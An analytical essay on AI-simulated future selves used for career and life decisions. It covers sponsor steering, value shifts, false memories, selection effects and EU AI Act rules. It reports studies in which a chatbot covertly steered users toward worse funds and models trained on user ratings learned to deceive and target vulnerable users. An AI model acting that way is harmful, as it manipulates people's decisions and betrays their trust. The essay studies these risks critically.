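People who would be glad either way tend to say that they can't go wrong, which Harman thinks is also a mistake. The girl can go wrong, since her life would go much better if she waited. Her later preference would be reasonable because by then she would love a particular child. At fourteen, she has no such child, so she has no reason to share that preference yet. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so it may make sense to adopt the belief of a better-informed future self, but what it is reasonable to prefer can change with the people one loves.

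Asking which older self is more pleased doesn't solve the problem either. Harman imagines Mary, who is barely managing with four children and knows that a fifth would make all of them considerably worse off. If she had the fifth, she would find the thought of that child not existing unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad of her prudence. Choosing by the stronger feeling would therefore lead her to have the fifth child, which is the worse choice.

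In another of her main examples, Harman argues that parents should choose a cochlear implant for a deaf baby, even though they could later be reasonably glad that they hadn't. Unlike the teenager's case, this one depends on her view that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, which she acknowledges is controversial.

Harman thinks expecting to be glad is usually a good reason to do something. She would be glad to have worked on her paper, for example, because working was the better choice. The reasoning fails when the gladness comes from misleading evidence, from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Simulated older selves are poor evidence by this standard. The ones built by Poonsiriwong and colleagues talk about partners and students the user has never met, and attachments like these would make a real person glad of almost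 any career.

A real doctor's approval is stronger evidence than a simulated doctor's because the real doctor could have said she regretted her choice. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 60% chance that medicine would suit her. Suppose also that 90% of doctors whom medicine suits say they are glad they chose it, as do 60% of those it doesn't suit. If one doctor like her, picked at random, says she is glad, the woman should raise her estimate to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.24), or about 69%. If a simulated doctor would say she is glad whether or not medicine would suit the woman, the woman's estimate should stay at 60%.

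If a good life consists of getting what one wants, the older self's gladness may be part of what makes a choice good, whatever its cause. But the woman would also get what she wanted if she became an engineer, so she would do better to ask what the older self is glad about and whether she cares about it now.

### Putting the hidden facts into words

Developers can supply much of what a simulation can't show by adding a sentence. The film of the happy marriage could have a caption explaining that the husband is having an affair and that his wife never finds out. Similarly, a picture of the tree in Williams's island story can't establish that nobody ever sees it, but the teller can say so.

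A caption saying that the woman's husband is unfaithful doesn't have to be true for a researcher to learn her preferences. The researcher can ask her to suppose that it is true and then ask which marriage she would prefer, as long as she understands the question. If she wants a forecast of her own marriage, someone has to know whether the caption is true, and no program has that information.

The reply works, but it weakens the case for vividness. If two films differ only in their captions, the captions contain everything she needs to choose between the marriages, and she could have read them without watching the films. The film can still help her understand what daily life with a kind husband is like.

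The film could also distract her from the caption. Researchers could test this by describing the faithful or the unfaithful marriage to different groups, in plain text or with a film, and asking how much people would want it on a scale from 0 to 100. If readers rated the faithful marriage at 85 and the unfaithful one at 35, while viewers rated them at 88 and 70, the affair would lower the rating by 50 points in text but only 18 on film.

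Viewers might have forgotten about the affair, or they might have decided that so much happiness made up for it. The researchers could ask them to recall the caption and then explain their rating. If most viewers didn't mention the affair until reminded, the film would have made it harder to find out what they wanted. In that case, developers should use pictures only for things the user would perceive, such as a night on the ward, and describe the rest, such as the beetle in its sealed cave, in plain words.

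## How can the system that makes the simulation steer its user?

Someone has to decide which parts of a possible life appear on screen, which go into a caption and which are left out. Those decisions influence the user even when nobody stands to gain from what she chooses. They are more worrying when a company makes money if she picks a particular option, or when its software has learned which futures people like to look at.

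### What counts as manipulation?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. By "covertly" they mean that people aren't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it if they tried.

Susser and colleagues contrast manipulation with persuasion, which offers a person reasons she can examine, and with coercion, which leaves her only one sensible option. Persuasion and coercion are usually done openly. Deception counts as a form of manipulation, since planting a false belief influences someone without her knowledge. Nudges, which change how options are arranged, may or may not be manipulative. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in a nutrition label, but think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may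 be manipulating its customers, because the placement works without their noticing. They add that manipulation can be justified if it does enough good.

A simulated older self can mix several of these in one sentence. Suppose the doctor tells the 24-year-old that training took ten years, that she would do it all again, and that she now drinks her coffee on the porch. The ten years are information if the figure is correct. "I would do it all again" sounds like a reason, but the simulated doctor never went through the training. A developer who expects the user to treat it as evidence is deceiving her. Telling her that the avatar is a simulation only partly solves this, because she still doesn't know that the designers required a happy ending.

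The smiling and frowning faces that Hershfield's team put beside a savings slider are harder to classify. Susser and colleagues ask whether a nudge exploits a weakness or tries to correct it. The faces may have corrected a habit of ignoring old age or exploited a dislike of being frowned at.

Requiring manipulation to be covert seems too strict for these tools. Susser and colleagues argue that people who notice an influence can take it into account, so an open guilt trip is at most a failed attempt at manipulation. But a user may know exactly why the designers gave the avatar her own face and still find it hard to disagree with. The broader sense of manipulation is more useful here, as influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses, whether or not she notices. Such influence is harder to resist when it is hidden.

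### Sponsors, biases and ratings

Suppose a tool makes a career in medicine look better than it should. A medical school might have paid the developer to arrange this. The language model might have developed a tendency to write happier lives for doctors, without anyone noticing. Or the developer might have trained the system on users' ratings, and users liked the happy doctors best. The woman would see the same avatar in each case.

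Only the medical school clearly meets Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires intent. Nobody intends a bias they haven't noticed, and it is debatable whether a company intends the results of training on ratings, especially once it has seen them.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested how far a sponsor could deliberately steer users. Participants in their online experiment decided how much to pay into an index fund, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same imaginary index. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final value.

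The choice has a correct answer, even though it looks like a trade-off. In an invented example, provider A takes $1 from each payment and 5% at the end, while provider B takes $4 and 3%. Someone paying in $100 at a time keeps 99 × 0.95 = $94.05 of each payment with A and 96 × 0.97 = $93.12 with B, before any growth. The index multiplies both amounts equally, so A is better whatever the market does. For payments of $200, the figures are $189.05 and $190.12, so B is better.

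Some participants could ask a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen provider. When it promoted the better provider, the share of people choosing correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher than without advice. When it promoted the worse one, the share was 29.3 points lower. An instruction that users couldn't see therefore made a difference of about 53 points. The chatbot was about as effective when people knew it came from a bank with a stake in their decision.

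Human advisers working on commission also steered people, but less effectively. They used much the same arguments as the chatbot, such as pointing to the fees. Greubel and colleagues tentatively suggest that the chatbot argued more persuasively, but their evidence consists of scores from GPT-5 mini, which also gave the advice.

Participants probably had no opinion about these funds beforehand, whereas the woman has thought about medicine for months, so she should be harder to sway, though perhaps not by much. Ruth Chang, the philosopher whose decision chatbot Gupta describes, argues that in a truly hard choice neither option is better overall, and the two are "on a par". If so, a small push could decide the matter. An investor can add up her fees later and find out that the adviser misled her, but the woman could not check her choice with a similar calculation.

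### Biases that nobody intended

Gupta mentions preliminary research in which a chatbot told richer people to dream big and poorer people to play safe. Gupta doesn't name the paper, but it is probably *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI* (Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang, 2026), which matches in subject and pattern. Ngangoue and colleagues asked ChatGPT about decisions such as marrying or having a child, and varied the social background of the person asking and of the adviser it was to imitate. The advice tended to confirm what people in low-income groups already do, but to make people in high-income groups reconsider.

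The paper's abstract doesn't mention risk, so the claim that ChatGPT advises rich people to take more risk calls for caution. The pattern is still troubling, because people who mostly know others like themselves may turn to a chatbot for a different opinion. Even when ChatGPT recommended the same choice to different groups, it gave them different reasons.

The user's own words can produce such differences too. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had people write requests for financial advice and gave them to GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model. The model advised men and women to put different percentages of their money in stocks. Two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third from the model responding differently to identical requests labelled as coming from a man or a woman. If the model recommended 66% in stocks to men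 and 60% to women, for example, four of the six points would come from the wording and two from the label.

*AI Financial Advice* then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice. It gave every group the same luck with jobs, income and investments, so any difference in wealth had to come from the requests and the answers. Simulated people ended up richer if they followed advice given to men, to people who knew more about finance or to people who had used AI before. On average, the advice was still closer to what economists recommend than what people were already doing.

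A life-story questionnaire collects many such labels because it asks about family, money and ambitions. Each user sees only her own simulated future, so she can't compare it with the one a richer user would have got. The researchers could find these biases only by changing one detail at a time and rerunning the model.

### Choosing what the user sees

A sponsor could influence the result in several simple ways. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers behind the life-path tool acknowledge that someone could program a future self to promote specific investments. A bank could also steer the user without having the avatar recommend anything, by simulating a retirement with its own fund and one with no savings, but leaving out a competitor's cheaper fund. The user would have to imagine retirement with the cheaper fund unaided, and it would seem vague beside the two simulated ones.

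The order and length of the conversations can also steer the user. Poonsiriwong and colleagues sensibly let users decide which older self to meet first, but another developer could easily make that decision for them. If a user spent ten minutes with an older self who was a doctor and three with one who was an engineer, the extra attention would favor medicine even if both told the truth.

A developer who wanted to promote medicine could easily adjust the endings without including a claim that anyone could call false. The developer could give both older selves happy lives but make the doctor's happiness more specific, with named patients and a particular joke at a retirement party, while describing the engineer only as "satisfied".

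A user might not always notice if the system changed her answers. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. The participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Someone who wrote that she would "quite like" to teach might therefore accept a simulated older self who remembers teaching as her great ambition. Her career matters much more to her than a stranger's face, which could make her more likely to notice the change, but she also has a vaguer idea of what she wants from it, which could make her less likely to.

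Omissions are harder to spot. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes someone with a better-paid job offer in another city, whose partner would rather stay. A chatbot could mention both considerations and still spend most of the conversation on the career. Similarly, a simulated doctor could answer every question honestly without bringing up her student debt, and the woman might not think to ask about it.

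A new option can influence people who don't choose it. Suppose a developer adds a second medical career like the first, but with longer hours and lower pay. Almost nobody would want it, yet it might make the original look better. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this decoy effect in 1982, using products such as cars and beer.

A vivid simulation may protect the user from decoys. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the decoy effect largely disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or could try them, instead of reading their qualities as numbers. A developer who wanted to use a decoy would probably do better with a table of salaries and hours than with an avatar.

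These methods work better for someone who knows the user's weak points. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 Australian newspaper report that Facebook claimed it could detect when teenagers felt stressed or worthless. Facebook replied that it had never used this for advertising. Users of future-self tools volunteer such information. The first *Future You* questionnaire asked about a low point in the user's life, and the answer would be about as useful to a dishonest designer as to a kind one.

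### One's own face as a salesperson

Software can now put a customer's own likeness in an advertisement. In experiments published in 2011, Sun Joo Ahn and Jeremy Bailenson showed people pictures in which either they or a stranger appeared to endorse an unfamiliar soft drink, for instance by wearing a T-shirt with its logo. People liked the brand more when they saw themselves promoting it, which the researchers called self-endorsement, even though they had never agreed to endorse anything.

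The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to things that relate to themselves and connect them with more of what they know. This is useful when the message is true. Jesse Fox and Bailenson reported in 2009 that people who had watched an avatar with their own face run on a treadmill said they exercised more over the next day than people who had watched a stranger's avatar run. A company could use the same effect to sell running shoes.

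A familiar face can also influence people who don't recognise it. Bailenson, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues blended voters' faces into photographs of two candidates for governor of Florida in 2006. The voters preferred the candidate who looked more like them, without realising why. When the researchers did the same with George W. Bush and John Kerry before the 2004 election, strong supporters of either party were unmoved, but independents and weak supporters leaned towards the blended candidate. A user undecided between two careers is more like the independents than the strong supporters.

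There is less evidence about likenesses made with current AI. Albrecht and colleagues compared text, voice and an avatar, but their trial can't show whether an avatar is more persuasive when it has the user's own face, because no participant met a persuasive older person with someone else's face. Until researchers compare the two faces using the same script, it is a guess that a user's face aged to 54 can promote a career as effectively as their present face can promote a drink.

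An older self may also have an authority that Ahn and Bailenson's pictures lacked. A woman looking at a picture of herself in a T-shirt knows as much about the drink as the person pictured, but she may feel that her 54-year-old self knows something she doesn't.

### What a conversation does by itself

Language models can be persuasive without a face. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, report that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion, since people can tell a researcher they agree without giving anything up. Still, donating is a much smaller commitment than choosing a career, and people who talk with a canvasser know what the canvasser wants.

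An earlier study led by Hackenburg examined what makes language models persuasive by having nearly 77,000 people talk with 19 of them about political issues. Training the models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling them how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Adapting the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This suggests that a developer could steer an avatar's users without knowing much about them, and that the avatar would probably become less truthful.

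Rahman and colleagues studied whether a chatbot affects people's values when it isn't trying to persuade them. They gave 200 American adults three dilemmas adapted from real Reddit posts, one at a time, and asked them to write advice for each. One was about the job offer in another city. Another was about a young man who wants to move out while his family depends on the rent he pays and his care for a disabled sibling.

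People worked on the first and last dilemmas alone. For the second, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. After each dilemma, everyone rated, from 1 to 6, how much they resembled people with various values.

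Rahman and colleagues compared the ratings for personal values, such as success, pleasure and independence, with those for social values, such as caring for others, security and tradition. After the conversation, people's priorities had shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those of the group that only read (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The shift occurred with all three models and was mostly in values to do with achievement and power. By the next dilemma, the difference between the groups had almost vanished.

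The study is stronger than most of the future-self trials because the researchers published their plan beforehand (preregistration) and the comparison group also read AI-written text. But people in the conversations also wrote messages, and the models' replies could include considerations missing from the fixed text. Explaining one's thoughts might have caused part of the shift, in which case a conversation with a friend could do the same. The researchers also didn't score which side people's advice favoured, so we don't know whether the chatbot led anyone to tell the young man to move out.

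Timing matters for anyone who uses simulations to find out what people want. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked participants about their choice shortly after the avatars finished talking. If conversation briefly makes personal success seem more important, that is a bad time to ask a woman whether she would rather have a prestigious career or live near her parents. Participants' opinions of the chatbots didn't predict how far their values shifted, so she couldn't easily judge the effect by how much she liked or trusted the avatar.

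A chatbot that does try to persuade may have a longer-lasting effect. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so within five minutes, and the change was still there two weeks later. Neutral conversations did not change people's judgements.

### False memories

Pictures can also affect what people remember. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a set of photographs, gave them an unrelated task, and then randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. One group saw the same photographs again, another saw versions edited by AI, a third saw AI-generated videos based on the originals, and the fourth saw videos based on the edited versions. Afterwards, they asked everyone about the original photographs.

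People who had seen videos of the edited pictures reported 2.05 times as many false memories as those who had seen the originals again, and were 1.19 times as confident in those memories. The edited still pictures also produced more false memories than the originals, but fewer than the videos.

Conversation can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime, then asked some of them questions about it that included five misleading ones. People questioned by a language-model chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as people who answered no misleading questions, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the misleading questions in a written survey. The number had not fallen a week later.

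Both experiments tested people's memory of things they had watched shortly before. A simulated future depicts something that hasn't happened, so nobody can misremember it in quite that way, but users might misremember what they wanted before the simulation. A woman who talks for ten minutes with a simulated doctor who describes dreaming of medicine since childhood might come to believe that she had the same dream. She would then mistake her new preference for an old one and see no reason to question it.

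Kathryn Segovia and Bailenson found something closer to this in 2009. They had 55 children imagine an unusual event, such as swimming with whales, or watch an avatar take part in one in virtual reality, or do neither. Among children of primary-school age, false memories of the event were more common in those who had imagined it or seen an avatar of themselves than in those who had done neither. Younger children formed false memories in every group. Adults are better at telling real events from imagined or simulated ones, and imagining the event made false memories more common without any technology, so the result gives little reason for alarm about a 24-year-old.

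The MIT researchers record which way users are leaning before they meet an avatar. They could easily check whether users remember this correctly by asking them a month later.

### When the most appealing future wins

A developer who wants users to be happy with the tool may still mislead them. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines people looking for a good future by having a powerful AI generate many possible worlds, which they can inspect before choosing one. A siren world is deliberately designed to look wonderful under inspection while hiding what is wrong with it. Armstrong also describes marketing worlds, which nobody designed to deceive. They rank highest because they do so well on whatever people check, but they may be terrible in other ways.

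Simple arithmetic shows how far the same kind of selection could mislead someone using a career tool. Suppose it generates 20 possible lives and shows the woman the most appealing. Each life has a true value to her, and the simulation makes it look somewhat better or worse than it is. Call the difference rendering error:

appeal = true value + rendering error

Suppose that true values and rendering errors are independent and follow bell curves with averages of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and s. The standard deviation of appeal is then √(1 + s²). The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected appeal is 1.87 × √(1 + s²). Only 1 / (1 + s²) of that appeal reflects true value.

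| Standard deviation of rendering error | Appeal of the winning life | Its expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect simulation) | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 5.90 | 0.59 |

With the larger errors, the woman would see a more attractive life than a perfect simulation would be likely to show her, but it would be worth about a third as much as the one a perfect simulation would have picked. This happens because the tool has selected the lives whose errors were most flattering, even though no one has lied to her.

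Generating more lives doesn't solve the problem. With the larger errors, going from 20 lives to 200 raises the winner's appeal to about 8.7 and its expected true value to about 0.87. She gains a little, but her disappointment grows much faster than her gain.

The method also favours options the tool has little information about. Suppose that ten of the 20 lives have rendering errors with a standard deviation of 1, because the developer used good data on those careers, and the other ten have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The winner will usually come from the second ten, even though the best-looking life in that group is worth 0.49 on average, compared with 1.09 for the best-looking life in the first. This is another reason to be careful with a career that a model suggests from outside the user's own list.

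In these examples, choosing the most appealing life is still better than choosing at random, which would give an average value of 0. This assumes that errors are unrelated to true value. But a trader's life may look glamorous for the same reason that it is risky. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of −0.5 with true value, the most appealing of 20 lives has an expected true value of about −0.35, so the woman would do better to choose at random.

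### Training on approval

Developers can build this selection into the model itself by training it to produce whatever users rate highly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users in several everyday settings. The models reliably learned to get those ratings through manipulation or deception.

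When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models also learned to pick them out and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. At that rate, a test with 50 volunteers would include one vulnerable person on average, and would have about a 36% chance of including none. Because the users in this study were programs, it doesn't show how often real people would reward such behaviour.

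Feedback from real users has caused a milder version of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too flattering. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened another signal that limited flattery.

A simulated older self seems especially exposed to this, because users can rate it only on how the conversation felt. A user can test a chatbot's recipe the same evening, but she won't know for decades whether a simulation of her future as a doctor was accurate, so her rating can't reflect its accuracy. If the developer also counted how often users came back, the training would favour older selves that people enjoy visiting. Such a self might never help the user decide, since someone who has decided has less reason to return.

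None of the MIT tools learns from ratings in this way, as far as their published designs show. But companies have usually trained the language models behind them on people's judgements of which answer is better, so the models may already tend somewhat to produce pleasing answers before a designer asks for a happy ending.

### How much should this worry anyone?

There seems to be no documented case of anyone using a simulated future self to manipulate people. The evidence for the danger comes from research on other subjects, such as soft drinks, index funds and photographs of crimes. In the life-path trial, it remained uncertain whether a single avatar pulled people towards its own option, and participants only stated what they would choose. If MIT's avatars, built to be as lifelike as possible, have trouble influencing people, a sponsor might too.

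Persuasion outside the laboratory often has little effect. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and estimated that contacting voters had, on average, no effect on which candidate they chose in a general election. Voters hear from both sides and have their own loyalties. People choosing a real career likewise have parents, friends and tutors to influence them. According to Susser and colleagues, the firm Cambridge Analytica claimed to tailor political advertisements to people's personalities, but a company that sells persuasion has an incentive to exaggerate how well it works.

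In a related objection to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that anyone who claims that manipulative technology makes people less autonomous must show this with empirical tests. The objection is fair when applied to claims about effects, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore the matter until the tests are done. A person can object to an adviser who secretly takes a commission without proving that the advice changed her mind.

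The sceptical case is also stronger for some kinds of steering than for others. The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues measured was small and soon disappeared, and giving someone false memories of photographs is very different from changing their career. Steering by a paid sponsor is harder to dismiss, because Greubel and colleagues found a large effect on choices with real payments, even with a small model, no avatar and no information about the user's hopes. Sponsors have also steered people's choices without AI. Greubel and colleagues cite research by Anagol and colleagues in which insurance agents on commission recommended products that were strictly worse than others on offer.

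Banks are already interested in simulated future selves. Two of the people who built the life-path tool with Poonsiriwong work at KASIKORN Labs, which belongs to the technology arm of a large Thai bank. The bank sells pensions, so it could benefit if an avatar encouraged users to save for retirement. There is no sign that the bank has influenced what the avatars say, and helping young people think about the future is a good reason for a bank to pay for research.

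## What safeguards exist, and do they work?

Some developers of future-self tools have proposed safeguards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry, for instance, about a career counselling app that simulates some careers more vividly because it has partnerships with certain employers. They recommend four design principles: balanced presentation, a clear statement that the avatar is a simulation, a way for users to correct it, and a design that supports users' own thinking. Their trial varied only the number of simulated options users saw, so it provides some evidence on balance but none on whether the other three principles work.

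### Showing both sides

One proposed safeguard is for a tool to present a future self for each option by default. Under this proposal, a developer who shows only one should tell users so and warn them that it may influence them. Showing a future self for each option prevents the simplest form of steering, in which the tool simulates one option and leaves the user to imagine the other.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that balanced presentation makes people engage more with the decision "without producing directional bias", but too few people changed their minds to establish that there was no bias. Of the 13 who switched after meeting both future selves, 8 moved to option A, so the true share could be anywhere from about a third to six-sevenths.

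The balanced condition, in which people met both selves, also led people to switch. It had the largest estimated effect on switching of any condition in the researchers' statistical model, though the estimates for the four avatar groups overlap too much to rank them.

Treating two options equally doesn't help if someone with an interest in the outcome chose them. The employer-funded app could present two jobs at partner companies equally and never mention a third job elsewhere. Even when the user names both options, equal treatment can mislead her if one is much riskier, as when the currency trader and the doctor both got happy endings.

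### Telling users that it is a simulation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest a label such as "This is one possible future, not a prediction", along with visual cues and regular reminders. These should help users who think a computer has forecast their lives. However, research on other AI-generated content suggests that people can believe a label and still be influenced by the labelled content.

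In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues reported an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although more than nine in ten people believed them.

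Video may be even harder to discount. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake, a realistic fake video, of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even though the researchers had warned them the video was fake and they believed the warning.

The suggested wording is also vague, because "one possible future" could mean a chance of one in two or one in a thousand. A more useful label might read, "We told this character to be happy with its career. It would say the same about any career you named." That would give the user a specific reason to ignore the avatar's contentment, rather than a general warning. Researchers could test the label by giving two groups the same avatar with different labels.

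Labels that reveal a sponsor have a poor record too. The financial chatbot tested by Greubel and colleagues was about as effective when people knew it came from a bank with a stake in their choice. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. One explanation is that the advisers felt they had given fair warning. A company that writes a chatbot's instructions might reason the same way.

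### Correcting the avatar and arguing with it

Under the third principle, users could flag details that seem wrong, ask for a new version or edit the story themselves. This works well for anything the user knows well. If the avatar exaggerates how much she wanted to teach, she can correct that if she notices. But she has never worked in a hospital, so she can't correct a mistaken account of what the work is like.

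Asking for new versions can also bias the comparison between options. Suppose that medicine and engineering would suit a user equally well, and that the appeal of each generated life varies at random. If she accepts the first life as an engineer but generates five as a doctor and keeps the most appealing, medicine will look better by 1.16 standard deviations on average. Developers could prevent this by generating the same number of lives for each option and keeping all of them on screen. Editing seems safer than regenerating, and it has the added benefit of making the user decide what she thinks.

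The fourth principle is that an avatar should be a partner in reflection, not an adviser. Poonsiriwong and colleagues base it partly on their marginal result linking a stronger sense of agency beforehand to changes of mind. But a clearer result in the same analysis was that, among people who started with similar agency, those who felt more of it afterwards were less likely to have switched (p = 0.014). The people who switched may therefore have come away feeling a little less in charge of their lives. Neither result is reliable, because both come from the same overloaded model.

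When a user asks "Was it worth it?", an avatar could support reflection by asking what would make it worth it to her. But even the neutral chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' study temporarily shifted people's values.

A user could also argue against the avatar. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting findings. People who were only told to be unbiased still found the study on their own side more convincing and became more extreme. Others had to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion, which largely removed the bias.

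The question also works for a simulated life. After hearing the doctor describe a grateful patient and coffee on the porch, the woman could ask whether the same story from the engineer would have persuaded her to choose engineering. If so, the story's appeal had little to do with medicine.

She could also write down two reasons why medicine might go badly, but she probably shouldn't try for ten. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than people who listed two did. They apparently took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there were few. Researchers don't seem to have tried either exercise with a simulated future self, which is a pity because both take little effort.

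### Safeguards in the procedure

As another safeguard, a developer could show several doctors, some of whom regret their choice, instead of one successful doctor. If three in ten doctors leave the profession within ten years, a program that drew five lives at random would show nobody leaving about 17% of the time, so it would be better to set in advance how many of the five leave. The unhappy lives need to be as vivid as the happy ones, or users will tend to forget them. This safeguard depends on good data about how often things go wrong, which exist for medicine but hardly for video game design. Seeing unhappy lives could also distress some users, so they should be able to stop.

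Users could read the same facts as plain text before they see the simulation, and make a choice after each. A woman who prefers engineering after reading and medicine after the simulation knows when she changed her mind and can look for the reason, though it may only be that she spent longer on the question. The plain text does not protect against omissions if the same developer chose what to include.

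Recording a user's choice and reasons before she uses the tool protects her against later misremembering what she wanted. Asking her again after a few weeks gives a temporary shift in values time to fade. Neither step would detect a change in values that was lasting but mistaken.

The best safeguard against a sponsor's influence is to have an independent developer build the tool, but independent developers can be hard to find. Even a university careers office may want to fill places on its own courses. An independent developer would also still depend on a language model with biases of its own. To check for these, it could give the same facts to models from two companies and compare the lives they describe. Any differences would come from the models, but agreement would not rule out bias, because both models may have learned the same stereotype.

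Reports from people who took each path are the only safeguard that adds information about how those paths turn out. The reports need to include people who left. They are harder to find because a hospital, for example, can't introduce someone to doctors who no longer work there.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation, and the ban could apply to these tools. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban in Article 5(1)(a) to apply. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant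 harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, but Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the guidelines are not binding.

The ban is broader than the philosophical definition by Susser and colleagues because it doesn't require intent. A system that learned to manipulate people because doing so earned it good ratings could break the law even if nobody intended it. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, which matters when an avatar has the user's own face. In *Recital 29* of the Act, lawmakers say virtual reality could make manipulation easier because it gives more control over what people perceive. A recital only helps to interpret the law, so this one doesn't prohibit virtual reality.

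The hardest condition to meet is significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed. Long-lasting or irreversible harm usually counts as significant.

Suppose a bank's avatar persuades customers to pay €200 a month for thirty years into a fund that charges 1.5% a year, when a similar fund charges 0.5%. If both funds grow by 5% a year before fees, each customer ends up with about €127,000 instead of €152,000. A loss of €25,000 each for thousands of people could well be significant.

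It would be much harder to show that an avatar had harmed the woman by steering her into medicine. A career lasts for decades, but someone would have to show that she was worse off than she would have been as an engineer. If the two careers would have suited her equally well, a court might find no harm, even though an avatar had produced her preference.

In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission considers it outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. By that reasoning, an avatar that secretly made people save a sensible amount would probably be lawful too. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) urged lawmakers to extend the word "behaviour" in the draft to cover preferences, but the final article still refers to behaviour.

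The Commission accepts that accidental falsehoods may not count as deception if the provider has warned users and the system isn't meant for a sensitive setting such as education. Developers might use this to defend an avatar's invented details as ordinary language model errors, but a careers tool for schools would be in a sensitive setting, and a happy ending isn't accidental if the designers requested it.

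Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and anyone can complain to the national authority. Systems built and used only for scientific research are exempt, which would cover many laboratory trials but not a public version of the tool.

Consumer law may be more useful in practice, because it has no threshold of significant harm. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices prohibit misleading practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision she would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts her decision. Someone persuaded by a private college's avatar to buy an expensive course would probably have a better case under these rules than under the AI Act.

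### Notices, faces and voices

Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* describes that exception as limited, so a developer shouldn't assume users know this just because they uploaded a photograph themselves.

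Companies and other professional users must also label deepfakes. According to Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations*, these include images, audio and video that closely resemble people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A user might mistake a generated hospital ward for a real one, though she is unlikely to think an aged portrait of herself is a real photograph.

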